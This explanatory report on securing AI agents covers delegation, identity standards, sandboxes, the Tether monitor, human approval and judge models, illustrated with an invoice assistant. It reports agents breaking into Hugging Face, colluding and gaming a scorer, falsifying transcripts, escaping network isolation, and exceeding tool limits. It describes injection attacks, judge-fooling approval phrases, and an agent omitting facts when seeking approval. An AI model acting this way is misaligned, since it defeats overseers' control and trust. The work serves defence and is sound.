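The component that decides on the agent's actions can close the gap by adding to the chain a step that removes the right to pay. But someone has to tell that component about the withdrawal, and it must make the same change to every chain through which the clerk's authority has passed. It may be simpler for the payment system to check, immediately before each payment, whether the company still permits it. That would cover all the agents, although it couldn't recall a payment already sent.

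### What the reference implementation measured

Tallam timed the reference implementation of the deciding component and also tested its correctness. In every trial, authority shrank along the chain as it should, and the evidence records passed every reconstruction test.

The perfect score for shrinking authority is only evidence that the code does what Tallam designed it to do. The component takes the intersection of permissions and blocks anything outside it, so a correct program should always pass. The trials don't measure how many tasks an agent can finish with its reduced permissions, or how much harm an attacker could do within them.

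Tallam did not test the full system on a live agent benchmark, but describes that as the next step and plans to use attacks based on AgentDojo. The design depends on the assumption that attackers can't take over the component that makes decisions, and a benchmark that leaves that component intact would not test this.

### Standards for agent identity

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a NIST project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would build examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide. It would initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as one that Northgate uses to send its invoices.

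The paper asks industry how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. In the Northgate run, for example, the need for a second mailbox search became clear only after the amounts differed. The paper also asks how to handle authority that a user delegates, revoke an agent's keys, and link its actions to a person's authorisation.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The description still calls the demonstration project "planned". In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity.

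Among the protocols that connect agents to tools, NIST's paper concentrates on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a standard way to find and use outside tools and data. As of February, MCP relied mainly on OAuth to authorise agents, a widely used standard that lets users grant an application limited access without giving it their password.

Tallam argues that OAuth's method for acting on someone's behalf isn't enough for delegation chains. The token it issues identifies the original user but doesn't naturally record every party in between. An application could also obtain permissions that an earlier agent in the chain never had.

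Several other standards, some of them unfinished, cover parts of the problem.

| Standard | What it could do for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Give the assistant a cryptographic identity separate from the clerk's |
| SCIM | Create, update and revoke that identity across the company's systems |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Let it request permission for a specific payment instead of payments in general |
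| Transaction Tokens | Carry the details of its authority from one agent to the next and reduce that authority at each step |
| AuthZEN | Give its tools a standard way to request a decision from a separate policy component |

NIST's August post argues that companies can already issue tokens that have narrow permissions and work only with a particular service. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards organisation, was more cautious in its response to a separate NIST request. It described identity infrastructure as still maturing and warned that people and agents expect finer control than companies have put in place. Both can be right, because the basic tools exist but few standards yet cover a whole delegation chain.

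Consumer agents are harder to manage because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to distinguish it from the customer if the two share a login. MCP's elicitation feature requests more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to obtain the user's password, which would bring back the problem of borrowed logins. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

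Companies are building products while this work continues. Forrester describes systems that give each agent a lasting identity, a human sponsor and permissions based on its role. It expects the largest cloud providers to have an advantage because they already run identity systems for big companies. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia has a platform that combines controls on agents' identity, authority and access with optional hardware monitoring. An official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) said the US government still had no shared system in August for identifying agents across agencies.

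### What a valid credential still allows

Credentials determine what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Suppose a fraudster emails the company an invoice for $480 that appears to come from Northgate but lists the fraudster's bank account. The planning agent accepts the invoice and tells the paying agent to pay it. The payment goes through because the user, the planning agent and the paying agent are all authorized to make a payment of that size, and every signature is genuine.

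Tallam claims that shrinking authority rules out the confused deputy. That is true of the trainee who asks about salaries, because the trainee is part of the delegation chain and the ledger can check the trainee's permissions. But the fraudster is outside the chain and only supplies an invoice that the planning agent reads, so the fraudster's lack of authority doesn't reduce the agents' authority. Tallam's design would stop a forged invoice for $5,000, which is outside the agents' authority, but not one for $480.

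The company could narrow the credential to permit payments only to accounts in its supplier records. This would stop the $480 payment, unless the fraudster had already persuaded someone to change Northgate's account in those records. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Agenra, where a compromised directory can supply the wrong address even when the gate follows every rule.

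Permission to read data has the same limitation. In Forrester's example, a support agent is allowed to look up individual customers. The agent makes separate, authorised queries for 200 records and combines them into a customer database that no employee has permission to export. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the agent's user may see the result.

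The narrowest useful credential for the Northgate run would permit one payment of $640 to the account on file. It would leave the assistant very little room for misuse, but someone would have to confirm that the company owes Northgate $640 before issuing it.

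## Which actions never reach the check, and what can be enforced beneath the agent?

A gate can refuse only the actions that pass through it. The gate in front of the invoice assistant's payment tool enforces the $1,000 limit only if the assistant has no other way to pay. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires this condition, and Ray's theorem about payment caps assumes it. A company can meet this condition fairly easily for an agent with four fixed tools, but not for one with a tool that can do almost anything.

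### Actions that bypass a gate

An agent that can run code can get around a gate by making its own tools, such as the email function in Kaptein and colleagues' example. Agents can also get tools from other people. Jin and colleagues list, among other threats, a plugin or sub-agent that lets an agent do more than its user expected. Calls to a new tool go unchecked unless someone connects the tool to the gate.

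A gate that receives every command an agent runs can still give little protection, because a command line can start any program on the computer and the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. In July 2026, OpenAI described an agent whose commands had all frozen because of stuck file searches. The agent ran "kill -9 -1", which ends every process that its account has permission to end. OpenAI rated the incident low severity, but a gate could have caught it only if the gate's author knew what "-1" means in that command. A command like "python tidy.py" is even harder to check, because its effects depend on a file that the agent may have written one step earlier.

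An agent that operates a screen sends clicks and keystrokes. If the assistant paid suppliers through the bank's website, a gate would receive the position of a click. The gate would have to interpret the screen to work out that the button there sends $640 to Northgate.

If a company hires another firm's agent to process invoices, the agent runs on that firm's computers, where the company can't install a gate. The company may get only a log.

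### Reviewing records afterwards

Reviewing the log can't prevent a wrong payment, as a check before execution can, but it lets the company try to recover the money, withdraw the agent's access and write a better rule. For the internal steps of some third-party agents, log review is the only option. It works only if the log is complete and accurate, and an agent may be able to tamper with the log.

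METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, making it look as if they had run different commands. All the falsification it found was small in scale. The agents had researched how to do it because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. A log is therefore more trustworthy if it comes from something the agent can't change, such as the payment system.

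The investigation also shows how much work a review can take. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Even with a third-party agent, the company controls its own systems. The agent can't pay Northgate without contacting the payment system, and the company can check the request there. Forrester describes products that approve, review or block requests at this boundary, depending on the tool, user or type of agent. These products can deny the agent a credential or a connection, but they don't affect how it plans and can't control what it does with data it has already received.

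### Controls beneath the agent

When an agent runs on the company's own computers, the company can also place controls in the operating system and the network. A program normally needs the operating system to open a file or make a connection, so an agent can't avoid these controls by choosing another tool.

A sandbox restricts a program to certain files and resources. A virtual machine gives stronger separation by simulating a whole computer. File and process rules determine which files a program may read or change and which other programs it may start or stop. Network restrictions determine which addresses it may contact. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia's OpenShell, which combines file restrictions in the core of the operating system with rules for network connections.

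The company could run the invoice assistant in a sandbox that contains the invoice folder but no customer files, and that can connect only to the mail server, the ledger and the payment system. If the assistant writes a script to read an invoice in an odd format, the script runs under the same restrictions. Network rules would also apply to an agent that got around the limits of its web-fetching tool, as Claude did in a case Anthropic reported in October 2026.

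These restrictions would not stop the script from contacting the payment system directly, because the assistant's payment tool needs that connection. The company can prevent direct payments by giving the payment credential only to the tool, which runs behind the gate as a separate program under its own account. The payment system then rejects the script's requests. Even a short-lived credential would let the assistant bypass the gate until the credential expired, so it is safer if the assistant never holds one.

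This arrangement fails if the agent can read the credential from the tool's files or memory, so it depends on the file and process rules to prevent that.

System-level rules also restrict an agent only as much as the permissions behind them do. In another incident from OpenAI's July post, an agent noticed a resource was missing and began logging in to other machines without a good reason. It got into machines belonging to the employee it was working for, but not into those of other employees.

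### The same rule for file tools and a command line

The company's second rule is that no customer data may leave the company. Suppose the assistant has access to a customer list and a status report, and may upload the report to a supplier's website. It uploads the report, copies the customer list into it, then uploads it again. The gate should refuse the second upload.

How easily a gate can do this depends on the tools. A typed tool, such as a copy tool that takes a source and a destination, has a fixed purpose and named inputs, while a command line takes any text.

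| Step | With typed file tools | On a command line | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload(report, supplier site) | A command that uploads the report | Allow |
| 2 | copy(customer list, report) | python tidy.py | Allow, and mark the report as customer data |
| 3 | upload(report, supplier site) | The same command as in step 1 | Refuse |

Steps 1 and 3 look identical with either kind of tool, so a gate without a record would have to treat them alike. With typed tools, step 2 names both files, so a gate that keeps a label for each file can enforce the rule. On the command line, a script's name doesn't show that the script copies anything.

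The gate could refuse every command it can't interpret, but this would block a lot of harmless work. It could instead let the script run and observe what it does, but by then the script might already have sent the customer list to someone.

### How Tether checks a command

Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in November 2026, can discard the effects of each command it runs.

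1. The command runs on top of a temporary layer. It can read the computer's real files, but any changes it makes stay in the layer.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things like open a file. A local program holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates these records into 11 kinds of action, including read, write, copy and upload.
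4. It checks the actions against the company's policy. If the policy allows them, Tether saves the changes to the real files and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether can record that the script in step 2 of the table read the customer list and then wrote to the report, whatever the script is called. This in effect turns the command into a typed action, so the rule for typed tools can apply.

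Each file has a confidentiality label, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. The agent also has a label, T, for the most sensitive data that has entered its prompt. A simplified upload rule is:

allow upload(f, site) only if label(f) ⊔ T ⊑ Public.

The symbol ⊔ takes the more sensitive of two labels, and ⊑ means "no more sensitive than". If the customer list is Sensitive, copying it into the report makes the report Sensitive, and the rule blocks the second upload. The rule still blocks the upload if the agent copies the list through several temporary files first, because each copy inherits the label.

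Copying a file doesn't change T, because the contents never enter the agent's prompt. The agent can still upload a different, public file afterwards. This is less disruptive than the earlier Northgate example, where reading one customer record blocked all outside email. But if the agent reads the list's contents, T also becomes Sensitive and the rule blocks every upload.

System calls show which files a program opened, but not what it did with their contents. Tether therefore treats whatever a program writes next as if it may contain anything the program has read. If a script opens the customer list only to count the lines, then writes "finished" to another file, Tether labels the second file Sensitive. This catches some leaks that would otherwise be missed, but also blocks some harmless actions.

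The temporary layer can undo changes to files, but not a network request that has already gone out. Tether checks each request against what the command has done so far, so it can permit a request before the command does something forbidden.

### What the proofs cover

Companies write Tether's policies in a small language within Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs that LeanGuard also uses. Sistla and colleagues proved that if any rule refuses an action, adding a more permissive rule can't reverse the refusal, and that no other rule can bypass a policy the company has marked as required. They also proved that the order of the rules doesn't matter and that a refused action leaves all the labels unchanged.

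They also proved that seven properties of the 24-rule policy in their experiments hold for runs of any length. For example, Secret data can't reach any host outside the local network, and an agent can't gain administrator rights after it has read sensitive or untrusted data. A language model writes such proofs and Lean checks them, so the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the model.

The proofs cover sequences of Tether's 11 actions. They don't show that Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. If Tether missed some way of copying a file, the copy could keep a Public label, and the policy would allow the upload.

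The researchers could only test the translation. They generated sequences of file operations with known correct answers, carried them out in randomly chosen ways, and compared the results with the known answers. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get around Tether in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each. At first, 40% of the attacks succeeded. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. After the researchers fixed the gaps they found, no attack succeeded, but a stronger attacker might find others.

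Tether also relies on the operating system and the sandbox. It is not designed to handle an agent that escapes the sandbox.

### What Tether blocked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. In some runs, the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. Their baseline was Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature in which a judge model reviews proposed commands, run with Claude Sonnet 5.

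| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode did not detect attacks inside scripts when the command line gave no sign of what the script would do. Giving Auto Mode Tether's policy reduced false blocks but did not make it catch more attacks.

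The table includes only runs in which Tether can model every action, which favours Tether. It leaves out runs with background processes or database queries, and attacks that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes. For example, an agent that sabotages code in a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about files or connections. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging the content.

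A stricter policy that intercepts all background processes and database use would cover another 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, respectively. The invoice assistant would then have to stop or ask a person at every ledger query.

The experiment's design also makes it hard to predict how well Tether would work in a company. The researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so the policy may do worse on new tasks. The main test replayed old runs, so it couldn't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The trial with Gemini let the agent keep trying after a refusal, but in a small artificial environment.

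Most of the 74 false blocks were arguably correct under the policy. In 50, the agent edited a protected file that the task didn't require it to edit, and in seven it contacted a website that the task didn't mention. The other 17 came from actions like searching a whole folder, which opens every file in it, including secret ones.

Even a low rate of false blocks matters when attacks are rare. If ten of a company's 10,000 runs contained attacks and these rates held, Tether would stop all ten and about 470 harmless runs.

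### Broad coverage or knowledge of the purpose

The operating system handles the files and connections of every program the agent starts, but its records don't show what the agent is trying to achieve. A connection to the payment system looks much the same whether the agent is paying a real invoice or a forged one. If the connection is encrypted, the operating system's records don't include the amount either. Tether currently decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in its experiments.

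A gate on the payment tool, by contrast, can compare a payment with the order, but it can't stop a script from sending the customer list to a website, because the script doesn't call that tool.

The company therefore needs the payment gate to enforce its $1,000 limit, and the separate credential to ensure that every payment goes through the gate. Labels on files can stop the assistant from uploading the customer list, but an email that paraphrases a customer's complaint may need a check on its content. When the company withdraws the assistant's authority to pay, blocking its connection to the payment system is enough, because no one has to interpret the assistant's next action.

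### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

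OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software packages that was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents discovered one another and began to communicate through this service. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

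Many of the agents had received benchmark tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents worked together to find a way to trick the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

The failure was in the service that the sandboxes shared. Agents needed to install packages, and the minimal permissions for doing so also let them communicate. Limiting each agent's permissions therefore did not isolate them from each other. Two copies of the invoice assistant could similarly exchange messages through a shared mailbox, even if the company had given them no tool for talking to each other.

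In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, the shared service became unstable and stopped on July 4. OpenAI began handling this as a security incident the next day, six days before the attack on Hugging Face started.

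METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour, mostly from July 7 to 13. It did not examine earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's planned fixes.

Two other cases from that month, which OpenAI reported in August, involved outside organisations testing its models. One tester, Irregular, told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. In the other case, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers, stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring the network helped here because it didn't depend on the intended isolation working.

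### Offline training and a central halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what each model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary isolates the whole cluster. SecurityWeek reported in August that OpenAI was changing its network so that an attacker who took over one workload could not reach the internet or internal networks through it alone.

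OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists three kinds of weakness these tests found: escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. This supports testing isolation repeatedly instead of assuming that a configured boundary works.

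Boundaries can still fail, so OpenAI also needs to be able to stop a model quickly. On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in the network configuration to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

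A central halt system now covers all the research jobs in which OpenAI's models produce output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the halt system fails, the models' output stops too. Otherwise, an agent or an accident that disabled the system would remove the means of stopping the agent.

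The 35-second delay occurs because the infrastructure temporarily stores the result of its last check on whether a model may run. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about relying on remembered permissions for this reason. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

The limit applies only after someone or something has decided to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came before that decision, so a faster halt alone would have saved little time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Stopping the model's output doesn't by itself stop a program the agent has already started or recall a payment that has already gone out.

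Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Isolation also becomes less practical once an agent has real work to do. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model, it can have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. The invoice assistant also needs outside access, because it can't pay or email Northgate from an offline sandbox.

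## When should a person or a second model decide?

The invoice assistant needs a person's approval to pay Northgate more than $1,000 in a day, and it may not send customer data outside the company. A gate can add up the payments, but it can't decide whether a $1,200 payment is sensible or reliably recognise customer data in an email. The company needs a person or a judge model for these decisions, and both make mistakes that don't occur when adding up payments.

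### What a person adds

A person may know things that no system records. If the head of accounts has heard that half of Northgate's last delivery arrived damaged, they might refuse a $1,200 payment that matches the order exactly. Kaptein and colleagues accept that a person who knows what has happened in a run can use judgement that no policy function can replicate. But they treat approval as a step in the run that can go wrong like any other. The company still needs a policy for when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what the approval permits.

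An approval should cover one exact action. If the head of accounts approves a $1,200 payment to the account on file and the assistant then changes the account number, the gate should require a new approval.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

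Anthropic therefore tested whether people were reading the prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A judge model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the judge allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

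The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Developers working on a live database might read more carefully. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. A company shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as evidence that an action no longer needs review.

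Some people stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

### A harmless request at the end of a bad run

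Prompts often contain too little information. In 31 of the file reports, the prompt showed a command, such as one to run a script, but not what the command would do.

Even a complete description of an action may not be enough for a reviewer to judge it, because the violation can occur earlier in the run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the approval prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

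Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six unsafe and six harmless requests. The last two prompts contained the same facts. One listed them chronologically, and the other added a sentence stating their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteers still had to decide whether that was allowed.

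| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

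Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the history. Stating the effect as well reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this may be chance, since the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to be alert. Reviewers who rarely see a violation would probably do worse. The better prompts also take about twice as long to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take the clerk 55 minutes.

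### An agent that chooses the facts

The agent often writes the request for approval. In an example from Forrester, an agent must refer its choice of vendor to a procurement manager. It reports that its preferred vendor has the lowest price, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves, and the log shows that the agent consulted a person as required.

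This can happen even when the agent isn't deceptive, because any summary omits something. The invoice assistant might ask the head of accounts to approve a $1,200 payment because the invoice matches the order, without mentioning that somebody changed Northgate's bank details yesterday.

The company can reduce this risk by building the approval request from its own records. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate recorder supplies the facts and never relies on the agent's account of what it did. For payments, the approval screen could always show the order, recent changes to the bank details and earlier payments to the same supplier. The approver would then see that the account had changed, but would learn of the lawsuit only if somebody had thought to include legal disputes on the screen.

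### Asking less often

Writing rules in advance can reduce the number of approval prompts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which some rules always block dangerous actions, others always allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The company sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

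Rules like these don't necessarily protect ordinary users better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a short simulation of one day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

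- One group decided on every action. They blocked 59.6% of the seven out-of-scope actions.
- For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that were out of scope. This group blocked 53.9%.
- A third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". They received 10.9 prompts on average and blocked 39.6%.

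The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it decided little in advance. When prompted, people approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions. Only 15 of the 148 that went ahead did so automatically. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

In this study, an action was "out of scope" if the task didn't require it, even if the user wanted it. Over 80% of the people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. The second group's result is still a warning for any company that has a model select cases for review, because people approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions even though the model had selected all of them.

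Another option is to ask people to approve plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect preference, not danger, but they suggest that people read plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of edits give the reviewer the most information, while most prompts in current products show a raw command on one line. A clerk could review the Northgate plan once, but the approval would not cover steps the assistant added later.

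Auto mode, the Claude Code feature that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, removes most approval prompts by sending commands to a judge model. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026. Control returns to the user after the judge blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

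### What Google's judge can see and block

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, let a company write rules in plain English for a judge model to apply. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a finance team's agent that may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses inside the company. The judge allows an email to the financial controller and refuses one to an outside investor.

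When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway holds the reply before it reaches the agent. The gateway gives the judge the user's request, the conversation so far, the company's rules, the list of available tools and the proposed call. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the judge checks whether the call matches what the user requested and complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a refusal. For example, if a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent's model proposes an email, the judge can refuse the call even if no rule mentions email.

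The judge acts only on proposed tool calls. In an example from Google Cloud, a company forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user and the agent can discuss a campaign freely, and the judge intervenes only when the agent's model tries to launch it. If the user writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, the judge allows the launch.

In that second version, the judge has verified only that the conversation contains a claim of approval. A clerk could get a $1,200 payment past it by typing that the head of accounts had agreed. The company should therefore use a gate that checks for the approval in a record that neither the clerk nor the assistant can write to.

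Google also warns that the judge's verdicts may vary. This conflicts with Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that the same inputs always give the same decision. The judge's logged reasons would still help an auditor understand what happened. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode that logs verdicts without blocking anything. The judge can't check replies that the model streams piece by piece, so the company has to turn streaming off.

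Google advises companies to write rules with exact limits, such as "$50", instead of words like "reasonable". But an ordinary gate can enforce an exact limit without error and with less computation than a judge. In Google's sample log, the judge used 1,859 tokens to check one refund. A judge is more useful for rules that no calculation can settle, like the one about customer data.

Anthropic's judge receives less than Google's. Anthropic says it gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's comments on them. Hidden instructions in an invoice therefore can't reach the judge directly, and the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. When Anthropic included the results and comments, the judge did worse on a test of agents that exceeded their instructions. But without them, the judge can't tell whether the agent found an identifier,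 such as an account number, in a record or made it up.

### Misses against false blocks

A judge typically scores each action by how likely it is to be a violation, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold the company chooses. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false blocks.

A common measure of a judge is the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve shows the share of violations the judge catches at each rate of wrongly blocked permitted actions, as the blocking threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen permitted action. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks violations higher scores 1.

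Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 97 from ordinary tasks and 35 from attacks. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, so even the best judge misranked about one in seven pairs of an ordinary instruction and an attack. However, the judges weren't given the tool calls or the context around the instructions. "Pay the new invoice" may be legitimate from a clerk and an attack from a stranger's email, so a judge given only the words can't always tell which it is.

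A second test shows how much context can matter. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the tool-output case, which was unauthorised, as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

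An AUC also doesn't determine how many harmless actions a gate will block at a given miss rate, so Ray set thresholds meant to keep misses below a target. At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. At a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

The 5% result probably reflects the small sample more than the judges. Ray used half of the 35 attacks, 17 or 18, to set each threshold. The standard form of this method, called conformal calibration, adds a safety margin of 1/(n + 1) for n examples. Here that margin is between 5.3% and 5.6%, which exceeds the 5% target, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. To guarantee a 5% limit this way, a company needs at least 19 examples of real violations, and many more if it also wants to allow much legitimate work.

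Anthropic's figures for the original auto mode come from actual tool calls. The mode's judge works in two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and the second reconsiders only what the first flagged.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 from Anthropic staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

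The second stage can release a call that the first blocked but can't catch one that the first let through, so adding it can only increase misses. Anthropic accepted this because the second stage cut false blocks to about a twentieth of their previous number. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

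Text written to influence a judge can also make it miss more attacks. When Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's approval, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

### How errors add up over a run

If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, Ray's formula for repeated attempts gives a 64% chance that the judge will miss at least one in a run with 20 violating steps.

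But most runs contain few violations, if any. If each of the 20 steps has a 10% chance of being a violation, the chance that a given step is both a violation and a miss is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The chance of at least one miss in the run is then

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 0.10.

The two results differ by a factor of more than six with the same judge, so a company needs to know both the miss rate and how often its agent attempts violations to work out its risk.

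Real errors are rarely independent. If a judge doesn't recognise order numbers as customer data, it will probably miss them every time. In the extreme case, where the judge either catches all 20 violations or misses all 20, the chance of missing any falls to 5%, but when that happens, all 20 get through.

False blocks accumulate in the same way. If the judge checks 200 harmless calls at auto mode's rate of 0.4%, there is a 55% chance of at least one false block. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, the six tool calls in the Northgate run would have a 41% chance of at least one. So a long task is practical only if it can continue after a false block.

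### Every step, or only some?

The case for checking every step is that any step can complete a violation. Kaptein and colleagues' policy function compares each proposed action with all of the agent's earlier actions, and a gate that skips some steps will have gaps in its record.

In an O'Reilly article on fast and slow paths, Varun Raj objects that this makes systems slow and fragile. Delays add up over a run with many steps, false blocks interrupt harmless work, and if the control system fails, every agent that depends on it stops. Developers then quietly bypass the controls to keep things running. He gives no measurements, but Claude Code users who turn off their prompts are doing much the same.

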